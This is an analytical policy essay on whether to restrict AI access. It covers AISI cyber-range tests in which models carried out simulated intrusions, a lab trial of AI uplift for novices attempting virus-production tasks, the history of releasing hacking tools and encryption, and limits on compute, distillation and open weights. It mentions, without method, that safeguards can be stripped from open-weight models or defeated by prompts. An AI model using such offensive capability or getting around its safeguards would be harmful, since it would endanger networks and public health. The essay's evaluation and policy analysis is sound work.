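| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | May |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December |
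| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every run that finished | December |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December |

The number of steps models completed on the first range also rose quickly. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

These early ranges were easy targets in important ways. AISI describes them as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has initial access. Nobody monitored them, they ran no security software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. Success on these ranges shows some skill, but not that a model could break into a defended network. In May AISI still listed performance against defended company systems among the things its evidence did not cover, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*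 (2026) reported.

Zero Energy closed part of that gap. AISI built the test with a security company and gave it automated protection software and separate zones for office, management and research systems. They did not plant a route for an attacker to find. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the models devised new techniques.

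Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important limits to this result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the main protections in Windows. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Most importantly, no security team was on duty. Fifteen hours is long enough for an alert team to notice an intruder, and nobody knows whether the models could have stayed hidden. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization.

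AISI also said that the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones. It regards its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The article also reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, but does not specify how much the AI contributed.

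None of these tests gave defenders a model, so the results measure offense rather than the balance between offense and defense. Access might help both sides, because if an intruder can find a way into a network for $168, the network's owner can find it first for about the same price. But the owner must also repair the flaw, which may mean replacing equipment or interrupting work. A useful next experiment would run the same range with an AI-equipped security team in some runs and an unaided team in others.

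Public versions of the hosted Astra models have safeguards against cyberattacks, but users can remove safeguards from open-weight models. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, and it later measured a smaller gap. If a similar lag persisted, an open-weight model able to complete Zero Energy could appear during 2027. AISI cautions that the past gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps.

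### Biology: a defense that must reach whole populations

A software company can write one fix and install it on millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and delivered, and then people have to agree to take it. An attacker needs to infect only a few people to start an outbreak. If each infected person would infect three others when nobody is immune, the outbreak starts to shrink only once more than two thirds of the population is immune.

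Defenders may remain at a disadvantage even if they have better AI than attackers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* suggests that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Bengio and colleagues cite a study indicating that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI could increase it.

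However, biological attacks are rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that people who want to commit mass murder seldom have the expertise and resources to make a biological weapon. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that existing defenses, such as restricting dangerous materials and equipment, "will also be effective against AI-enabled bioterrorism."

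That is true of each order that a supplier refuses but, as with the hospitals, more attempts can mean more successes even if the defense works as well as before. If controls stop 95% of attempts, the expected number of successes in a decade rises from 0.1 with two attempts to 1 with twenty.

AI may also make existing controls less effective. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents outperformed the median human expert on three digital biology tasks, one of which is relevant to screening DNA orders. Existing controls are worth strengthening, but their past record does not show how well they will work against attackers who have better help from AI.

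### The laboratory trial and what came after it

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomized trial so far of whether AI gives unskilled people the practical ability they lack. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus. Of these, 77 could use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

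The trial's main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them, so the trial found no significant benefit from AI. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

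Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how plausible different effect sizes are. The model estimated that success on a typical task was 1.42 times as likely with AI, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI slightly reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, which they had registered in advance.

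The low completion rate also means that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial may overstate what a real attacker could do, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but it may also understate how much AI can help now, because the models they used are more than a year old.

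Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Many people had instead explained the result by a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from working with one's hands. Better models would do little to supply that skill, but they could give better advice.

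Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested the two explanations by reviewing the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. One task began with a planning problem that participants could solve entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having solved it, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could work. Of those 29, 12 succeeded in the hands-on part, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 are counted. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes behind these failures. This is a reason to expect more uplift from current models, but the paper reanalyzes an earlier trial and does not measure that uplift.

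Digital tests have found larger effects. In one study, described in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet on tasks that involved no laboratory work. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on attackers' inexperience in the meantime, because the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

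Trials are also slow compared with releases. In an account published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, a member of the trial team counted four new frontier models launched while the experiment ran. The team member proposes running further trials about twice a year, so that developers can tighten safeguards if a trial reveals a problem, but notes that this does not work for releases that cannot be rolled back, including every open-weight model.

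### Which fields support wide access

The case for wide access is strongest where many defenders can act quickly and use the same tool to fix the weaknesses an attacker would exploit. Software development is a good example. Thousands of companies and volunteer projects need to search their own code for flaws, and no government could draw up a complete list of them. The defenses in the hospital example also make phishing a poor reason to restrict language models.

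The case for wider access is weaker for owners of old or neglected systems, who gain little from learning about flaws they cannot repair. For a model as capable as those that solved Zero Energy, this favors giving software makers and security teams access first and publishing the weights later, if at all. More than 80 security leaders objected when the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June. Krikorian reports that they said the order took tools away from defenders while similar capabilities remained available elsewhere. Their argument supports broad access to hosted models but does not require publishing the weights.

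Open models already do harm when people use them to make sexual images of others without consent, and the victims can do little to defend themselves. Kapoor and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop the general image models from spreading, and favor action against versions adapted to make such images and against the sites that distribute the images.

The case for unrestricted access to the most capable models is weakest in biology. The people who would use such a model to design vaccines or improve screening work mostly in laboratories, companies and public agencies that a developer can identify and vet. The UK is trying vetted access with its AI Biosecurity Lab. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab has £100 million in government funding and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google DeepMind plans to give the lab trusted access to its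 models. Vetting can exclude capable researchers in poorer countries or small institutions, but a developer can admit them later, whereas it can't undo a mistaken release of weights.

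## What does the public release of hacking tools and encryption show?

Computer security experts have argued for decades about whether to publish dangerous knowledge or share it only with people they trust. Researchers have released descriptions of software flaws, programs that exploit them and tools for breaking into networks, often despite warnings that criminals would benefit most. Narayanan and Kapoor see this history and the US government's attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s as evidence that society can cope with such releases.

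### The dispute over disclosure

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can tell only the company that makes the software or publish the flaw at once, which is called full disclosure. Supporters of full disclosure argue that it forces companies to act and lets customers protect themselves. Critics reply that it tells attackers about the flaw before anyone can fix it.

Some evidence suggests that publicly disclosing software flaws makes vendors patch them faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from the security website SecurityFocus and from CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates responses to software flaws. It estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. A 2016 post on the blog The Shape of Code re-plotted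 the data and questioned this popular belief. But a simple plot doesn't adjust for the severity of a flaw or the type of vendor, both of which affected patching speed in the original analysis.

Evidence also supports the critics. Ransbotham and Mitra (2016), in *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, report that full disclosure leads to attacks, but that the attacks end sooner.

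Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the vendor privately and sets a deadline for publishing the details. Google's deadline is 90 days in most cases, according to Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?*, and its Project Zero team later added 30 days for customers to install the patch. The deadline keeps pressure on the vendor, and the delay gives defenders a head start, much as staged release is meant to do for AI models.

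### The SATAN scanner

In April 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, or SATAN, free on the internet. It scanned a network, listed the weaknesses it found and explained how to fix them. *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* (Brown, 1995) quoted an industry newspaper that compared the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics over the plan to release it.

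Farmer and Venema gave defenders time to prepare. *Summary*, a post on a mailing list for system administrators, lists the planned release dates: 24 February for selected experts, 15 March for selected major sites and 5 April for the public. The public could read the documentation three weeks before getting the program. Two days before the public release, the CERT Coordination Center published *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), an advisory based on a test version.

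Defenders used that time to prepare. The University of Pennsylvania planned to scan its own network first thing on release day (*SATAN program may wreak havoc on Internet*, The Daily Pennsylvanian, 1995). A US Department of Energy security team wrote Courtney, a program that detected SATAN scans. In the same team's guide, *A Look at SATAN*, Fisher (1995) told administrators that a system's safety depended on who ran SATAN on it first. He added that most of the weaknesses were easy to address, but some had no satisfactory solution yet.

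Two days after the release, Klaus (1995), in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, joked that the internet had survived. He thought few hackers would bother with SATAN because it needed so much memory and so many other packages. Klaus had written a rival scanner and announced a new version of it in the same message. Bicknell (1995) replied that any computer science student at his university could run SATAN easily. He agreed that the fears were hype and expected administrators to fix the holes on almost every machine within a week, but he worried that people would add modules to search for other flaws.

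Neither man had figures on break-ins, and two days was too short to judge. The episode still shows that predictions of immediate disaster can be wrong. It is weaker evidence about tools that discover new flaws, because every flaw on SATAN's list was already public. Information about those flaws was scattered and hard to find, so SATAN's marginal risk came from its convenience.

### What follows the release of an exploit

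An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, so publishing one goes further than describing the flaw. Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* covers almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. It combines records of attacks with data on how quickly nearly 500 organizations repaired their systems. Kenna, which sells software for managing such flaws, commissioned the analysis from Cyentia.

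Exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws. Attackers used 3.7% of all the flaws, including 1.3% that had exploit code. They therefore used 20% of the flaws with exploit code (1.3 ÷ 6.5) and about 2.6% of the rest (2.4 ÷ 93.5). Among the flaws that attackers used, those with exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organizations.

These comparisons probably overstate the effect of publication, because a flaw in popular software attracts both researchers who write exploits and criminals who want to use them. The first volume of Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* provides stronger evidence: the number of detected attacks rose fivefold when exploit code came out. Even so, some researchers may have published code because a flaw was already attracting attention.

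The analysts also compared exploits released before a patch with those released after it. Attacks came an average of 98 days earlier when the exploit came first. Their previous volume had put the difference at 47 days, and they note that it grows the longer they follow the flaws. They then tested two explanations that would have favored early release:

- **Early exploits might prompt organizations to repair their systems sooner.** In fact, repairs in the first year took an average of 63 days when the exploit came first and 53 days when the patch did.
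- **Early exploits might help security companies detect attacks that were already happening.** But detection rules tended to appear more slowly when the exploit came first. Less than 0.2% of all recorded attack activity occurred on the first day a rule was in use, which suggests that most of it came later.

Cyentia concludes that releasing exploits before patches helps attackers more than defenders. This is compatible with Arora and colleagues' result, because they measured how quickly vendors produce a patch, while Cyentia measured how quickly customers install it. A weakness of Cyentia's comparison is that exploits may come out before patches when a vendor is slow or a flaw is hard to repair, and such flaws might have done more damage anyway.

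Whether attackers or defenders are ahead depends on the measure. Volume 7 found that defenders repaired flaws faster than attackers exploited them throughout the two years studied. But *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020), based on 473 exploited flaws, found attackers ahead for about 9 of 15 months, and for 12 of 15 months when exploit code came before the patch.

### Tools shared by testers and criminals

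Many organizations hire penetration testers to attack their networks and report the weak points. These testers use much the same tools as criminals, including Metasploit, a framework that collects exploits; Mimikatz, which extracts passwords and other credentials from Windows computers; and Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for imitating an intruder.

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, set out to measure how widely attackers had adopted publicly released hacking tools. In *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020), he notes that the dispute over publishing them had gone on for years with very little evidence on either side. According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), his team derived code fingerprints from 80 open-source projects and searched for them in millions of malware samples. The team used reports from security companies to add 29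 script-based tools.

Litvak found that attackers at every level, from ordinary criminal gangs to state-backed groups, used public tools. The least capable groups copied code they barely understood. More capable criminals customized the tools, and the most sophisticated groups built them into their own software. The group Turla used Metasploit to get into networks partly because its wide use makes an attack hard to trace.

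Two of his findings complicate the case against publication. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) reported that attackers rarely used public tools for stealing credentials because underground forums offered better ones. Withholding a public tool therefore does not always leave criminals without one. Reused code can also expose attackers, as when Intezer found many almost undetected malware samples from the Lazarus group by searching for one public library.

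Other counts also suggest heavy use. According to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*, the security company Recorded Future studied the servers that attackers use to control hacked computers. The company linked 1,441 of them to Cobalt Strike and 1,122 to Metasploit, together a quarter of the total.

Criminals got hold of the hacking tool Cobalt Strike even though it is sold under license. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), an entry in a public catalog of attackers' methods, notes that attackers may steal licenses or crack trial versions. A hosted AI model would be harder to copy in this way.

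These studies show that attackers benefit from public tools, but not whether defenders benefit more. None of them measured how many break-ins testers prevented by finding a weakness first. Litvak told The Daily Swig that he had seen no hard data on the benefits, and he doubted the value of tools that pack everything needed for an intrusion into one program.

### The argument from fuzzers

In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan cite flaw-finding tools in their argument against restricting AI. Fuzzers run a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see what makes it fail. Symbolic execution engines work out which inputs would send a program down each possible path. Kapoor and Narayanan call these tools "superhuman" because the tools have long found flaws on a scale no person could match.

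Such tools were free to download, yet they came to be used mainly for defense. Organizations that wanted safer software paid for much of the tools' development, and defenders had the usual advantage of better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that language models bring real improvements, but ask why these should require extraordinary government action when society has already adapted to a much larger change, from unaided people to automated tools.

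Their argument shows that a tool can outperform people at finding flaws without giving attackers a lasting advantage. It is less convincing as a measure of how much AI adds. Their chart comparing unaided researchers with automated tools is "stylized", meaning it illustrates the claim but isn't based on measurements, and they give no figures for how often attackers used fuzzers.

They also admit that the early transition was not "smooth or painless". They write that the balance between attackers and defenders was completely upset for a brief period, and that government action on cybersecurity might have reduced the harm. Such a period can include attacks like the Slammer worm of 2003, which infected about 75,000 database servers within minutes and halted many networks, as Kristoff recalls in *Remembering SQL Slammer*. A patch had been available for six months, according to the blog post *SQL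 Slammer aftermath*, but many owners did not know they were running the vulnerable software.

Similar trouble continued long after the internet's early years. Mirai, a program that took over internet-connected devices, appeared in 2016, and SecurityWeek reported that copycat versions followed the release of its source code. Society absorbed these attacks and adjusted, but the people whose systems went down bore the harm.

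### Encryption in the 1990s

The US government feared that encryption would let criminals hide their communications from the police. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the government imposed export controls on encryption software and proposed mandatory backdoors so that officials could always read private messages. It also opened a criminal investigation under the Arms Export Control Act into a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source code of RSA, a widely used encryption algorithm.

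Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions. Encryption became the basis of digital security and made online banking and shopping possible. The gang in the hospital example also used it, to lock the patient records. Kapoor and Narayanan do not estimate how many investigations encryption frustrated, so they describe its benefits better than its harms.

In a related case after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. But governments have not always backed down in such cases. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that terrorism with dynamite helped drive the growth of FBI surveillance.

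In 2026, JP Schnapper-Casteras of the Atlantic Council drew on the encryption dispute to oppose a US ban on Chinese open-weight models. He is also a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI. He wants regulators to focus on "conduct, not code", for example by prosecuting trade-secret theft. This approach works when the state can catch offenders and society can tolerate the harm they do before being caught. It would protect poorly against a release that helped someone start a pandemic.

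Encryption also differs from hacking tools in that it protects its users even if criminals have it too, whereas finding a flaw protects no one until somebody repairs the flaw. The encryption dispute is therefore good evidence that restricting software can obstruct valuable defenses, but weak evidence about how much damage an offensive tool would do.

### How well the comparison fits AI

The biggest difference is the skill required. Litvak found that attackers rarely adopted tools that took a deeper understanding to use, even clearly powerful ones, so he advised researchers to make their offensive tools more complicated. Recorded Future's researchers attributed the popularity of some tools partly to graphical interfaces and thorough documentation. This suggests that difficulty helped to keep attackers from using earlier tools.

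Fuzzers may have become defensive tools partly because defenders were the ones willing to do the setup work. AI could remove much of the protection that this setup requirement provided. Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (2026) quotes an account of early tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 found serious flaws without special tools or prompts, whereas security teams had invested heavily in infrastructure for fuzzing. The model read code as a human researcher would, for example by studying past fixes.

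AI can also do more of an attack by itself than older tools can. After a fuzzer makes a program crash, a person usually has to work out whether the crash matters for security and how an attacker could use it. In the Zero Energy tests described earlier, the Astra models carried out entire intrusions without human help. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that an AI agent only has to excel in speed, scale, scope or sophistication to be useful to an attacker, even if people are better at other things. Agents can also run the older tools. The MITRE catalog lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure in which the attacker used publicly available software.

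Disclosure rules depend on defenders having time to respond. Cyentia's analysts described attacks on known flaws as developing slowly. Organizations took 97 days to close half of those flaws, even when the patch came before the exploit. Schneier on Security suggests that attackers could start finding flaws during an operation instead of months in advance. They could then use a flaw before anyone could report it. Defenders may become faster too. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* describes a future in which AI finds and patches flaws while developers are still writing a program, leaving few that are easy to find.

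That would help new software more than the systems already in use, where the ability to patch varies widely. In Cyentia's data, organizations took about 22 days to repair half the flaws in Google and Microsoft products, but about 900 days for Linux and SAP. Defenders of Siemens products, which include industrial equipment that is hard to update, were ahead of attackers for only 3 of 24 months. A scanner with a fixed list of flaws becomes less dangerous as people repair them, but a model that can discover new flaws remains useful to attackers. Bicknell worried about an early version of this problem in 1995, in the form of add-on modules.

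Biology has only a partial equivalent of a patch. Kapoor and Narayanan propose asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, so that authorities can find gaps in the controls on materials and DNA orders. Their proposal resembles penetration testing. Suppliers could close some of the gaps quickly by updating their screening software.

Unlike someone who finds a software flaw, a researcher who discovers how to make a virus more dangerous has no vendor to notify, and publishing the method would give it to attackers without prompting anyone to produce a quick fix. The history of security tools therefore supports publishing the details of a screening gap once suppliers have closed it, but it offers little support for publishing methods of making pathogens.

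## Can limits on who builds or runs AI be enforced as it gets cheaper?

Keeping a dangerous model private protects the public only until someone else builds or publishes a similar one. How long that takes depends on whether a policy targets the most advanced models or a fixed level of capability. Toner uses this distinction to explain why AI nonproliferation would be harder than nuclear nonproliferation.

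Training the most capable AI systems costs more every year, so a government that wants to control only those systems has just a few organizations to watch. A fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice attack the US power grid, may at first require one of the world's largest computing clusters, but Toner writes that a couple of years later a gaming chip in a laptop is often enough.

She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. To prevent biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, limits have to cover any model above a fixed level of capability, because a terrorist needs a model that is good enough, even if it is no longer the best.

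### How fast the cost falls

If reaching some capability costs C today and the cost falls r-fold each year, then after t years

cost = C ÷ rᵗ

The table applies this formula to an imaginary capability that costs $100 million when a developer first reaches it. Both rates are illustrative.

| Years since a developer first reached it | Cost if it falls 3-fold a year | Cost if it falls 6-fold a year |
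|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $17 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $2.8 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $460,000 |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $77,000 |

Anson Ho and colleagues at the research organization Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the yearly factor was about 4.

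After four years, the $100 million capability would cost about $9 million at the slow end of Ho's range and about $130,000 at the fast end. A government could plausibly track everyone who spends $9 million on training an AI model, but not everyone who spends $130,000.

Ho's estimate leaves out the falling price of computing, so the total cost of computing probably falls faster than estimated. But the estimate also excludes salaries, data and failed experiments, and an average for language models may not hold for a particular hazardous skill.

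Most attackers would never train a model, because they could download one that somebody else had paid to train. Falling costs matter partly because they increase the number of developers who can train a model with the dangerous capability, and any one of them can make it available to everyone by publishing the weights. If ten developers can afford to train such a model, and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing the weights, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

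### Three pillars of nonproliferation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose three ways to keep such capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states:

- **Compute security** means knowing where advanced AI chips are and stopping smugglers from diverting them. Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient, and inspectors would visit data centers. Chips could also report their own location, or stop working without regular authorization.
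- **Information security** means protecting model weights and research ideas from hackers, and from employees who want to publish them.
- **AI safeguards**, which their paper calls AI security, are measures that detect and prevent malicious use. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests and check who their customers are.

Each pillar holds up against some ways of getting around the limits and fails against others.

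| Way around the limits | Compute security | Information security | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training | Weakens as fewer chips suffice | Slows the spread of new methods | No effect on models that others train |
| Distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) | Raises the cost, but cannot stop the copying | Little help, because customers receive the outputs | Can detect and block it |
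| Theft of weights | Limits how widely a thief can run the model | Main defense | A thief can remove them |
| Chip smuggling | Main defense | No effect | No effect |
| Open release abroad | Can delay the training | No effect | Users can remove them |

#### Chips and rented computing power

A recent US rule illustrates how a limit on chips becomes outdated. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to supply Chinese firms with large amounts of advanced computing power from data centers outside the United States. The threshold is roughly equal to 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

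An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 750 H100s can perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵, according to Epoch AI figures in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A cluster of that size, just under the threshold, would therefore need about two years to repeat one of those runs and more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations.

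That barrier weakens as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would be within the small cluster's yearly capacity in a little over two years. At 6-fold, it would take about 16 months. To keep a fixed capability out of reach, the government would have to keep lowering the threshold and license smaller and smaller customers.

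The rule also covers a gap in the plan against smuggling. A chip that reports its location would reveal a move from Singapore to China, but not remote rental by a Chinese company, because the chip would stay at its licensed location in Singapore. Stopping such rentals requires data-center owners to know who their customers are, including those who buy through someone else. ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports that the rule restricts supplying computing power through intermediaries.

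Early reports suggest the rule is having an effect. The Beijing developer Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that losing all overseas access could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more. The company has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. It has also looked harder for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, so it may recover some of the computing power it loses.

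Guidance published on 1 December gives some existing suppliers until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Officials will decide case by case, so how strict the rule is in practice will depend on which licences they grant.

#### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from another developer's expensive training run without paying for it. The developer sends a more capable model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the architecture.

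Blocking this traffic seems to work up to a point. People familiar with the companies told Reuters that better protection against distillation had slowed Z.AI and Moonshot, and had contributed to Z.AI missing its November release date for GLM-5.5. But one of them said Moonshot had begun distilling from Google and Meta models instead. If so, one company's strong protections do little for the public while a rival's model is easier to copy. These claims need some caution because the sources are anonymous and the US companies compete with the developers they accuse.

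Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation mainly slow updates to existing models, while limits on computing power slow the large training runs behind new flagship models. The two therefore complement each other.

#### Theft and publication

Hendrycks and colleagues want information security to stop theft by well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but they consider security against a superpower implausible. They note that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies. Removing these researchers would drive talent abroad and still leave other routes for espionage.

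They think publishing a model's weights may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because publication gives the weights to terrorists as well as governments. It is reasonable to prioritize preventing publication, but a US company that guards its weights perfectly cannot stop a foreign company from publishing the weights of a model that is nearly as capable.

Safeguards do not solve this problem, because users can retrain an open-weight model to remove them or, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, find prompts that defeat them.

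The three pillars together are more convincing when aimed at frontier AI. Toner accepts that chip controls could reduce the number of organizations able to build the largest clusters, which may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but she considers them useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement. Hendrycks and colleagues aim their nonproliferation plan at people working on that small scale, while the November rule restricts companies trying to catch up with the frontier.

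### How far open models lag behind

The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones directly measures how long a capability stays out of general circulation. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months. AISI's 2025 figure for cyber tasks was 6 to 10 months, but it later measured a smaller gap.

The figures differ partly because they measure different abilities. Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks, while AISI looked only at hacking tasks. An open model can catch up on the average and still be worse at attacks that take many steps. Developers may also tune their models for well-known public tests, which would make the general gap look smaller than it is. AISI's measure is more relevant for a policy on cyberattacks.

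A lag expressed in months also depends on how fast the best closed models are improving. Suppose the best open model is 5 points behind them on some index. The lag is four months if the closed models gain 15 points a year, but it grows to six months if their progress slows to 10 points a year, even though the open model is no further behind in ability.

Neither figure counts the time a developer spends testing a finished model before release. Toner's adaptation buffer begins with a clear warning that a capability is coming, so it can be longer than the lag between two public releases. Even so, a lag of months is much shorter than the four years in the cost table. Some large companies working close to the frontier publish their models' weights, so attackers do not have to wait until they can afford to train such models themselves.

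### The dispute over Chinese open models

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with more than 2 trillion parameters. Some US officials then suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Tech Policy Press, a publication on technology and democracy, describes the industry campaign against these proposals. The campaign's best-known document was a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership".

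Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage companies from investing in frontier models. A company has less reason to spend billions on a model if customers can soon download a similar one for free. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that this view misunderstands how markets create value. It recommends a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely, and urges the government to abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims.

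The effect on investment matters to US industry but has little to do with terrorism. A government could want to protect frontier developers from cheap competition even if no open model posed a security risk. A dangerous open model would also be dangerous whether its developer trained it honestly or copied it from a competitor.

An article in Just Security, a forum on law and national security, argues that ending open-weight development in the United States would probably lead many universities, start-ups and governments to use Chinese models, because they cannot afford to depend on proprietary systems. Another article there argues that export controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about domestic misuse.

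Tech Policy Press agrees with the campaign that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that open models should still be subject to rules on reducing risk. Developers of both open and closed models would have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. This duty would be most effective before release, when a developer can still decide not to publish the model.

#### Where export controls can reach

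Export controls normally govern what leaves a country, so they are poorly suited to restricting a model published in China. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still reduce risk after developers have lost control of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints, where many users depend on a few suppliers.

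The June order against Anthropic relied on the models being hosted. For published weights, the events of 2026 suggest three other ways a government might act. It can limit the chips and rented computing power that a foreign developer uses for training, as the November rule does. It can support efforts to block distillation. It can also restrict the companies that host a published model for paying customers. None of these would stop someone who already has the weights and enough hardware from running them.

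#### The First Amendment

A US ban on publishing weights would also raise a First Amendment question, because publishing software can be a form of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case over the encryption controls of the 1990s, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also accepted that what the code can do is relevant to whether the government may regulate it.

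Publishing model weights is less clearly expression than publishing source code, because programmers can read code, but nobody can read a trillion numbers and understand the ideas in them. Those who consider it expression can reply that researchers study and modify weights and share the results. A rule against selling hosted access to a model would probably be easier to defend in court than a ban on publication, because it looks more like ordinary commercial regulation.

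### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed limits of their own in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The notice would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence.

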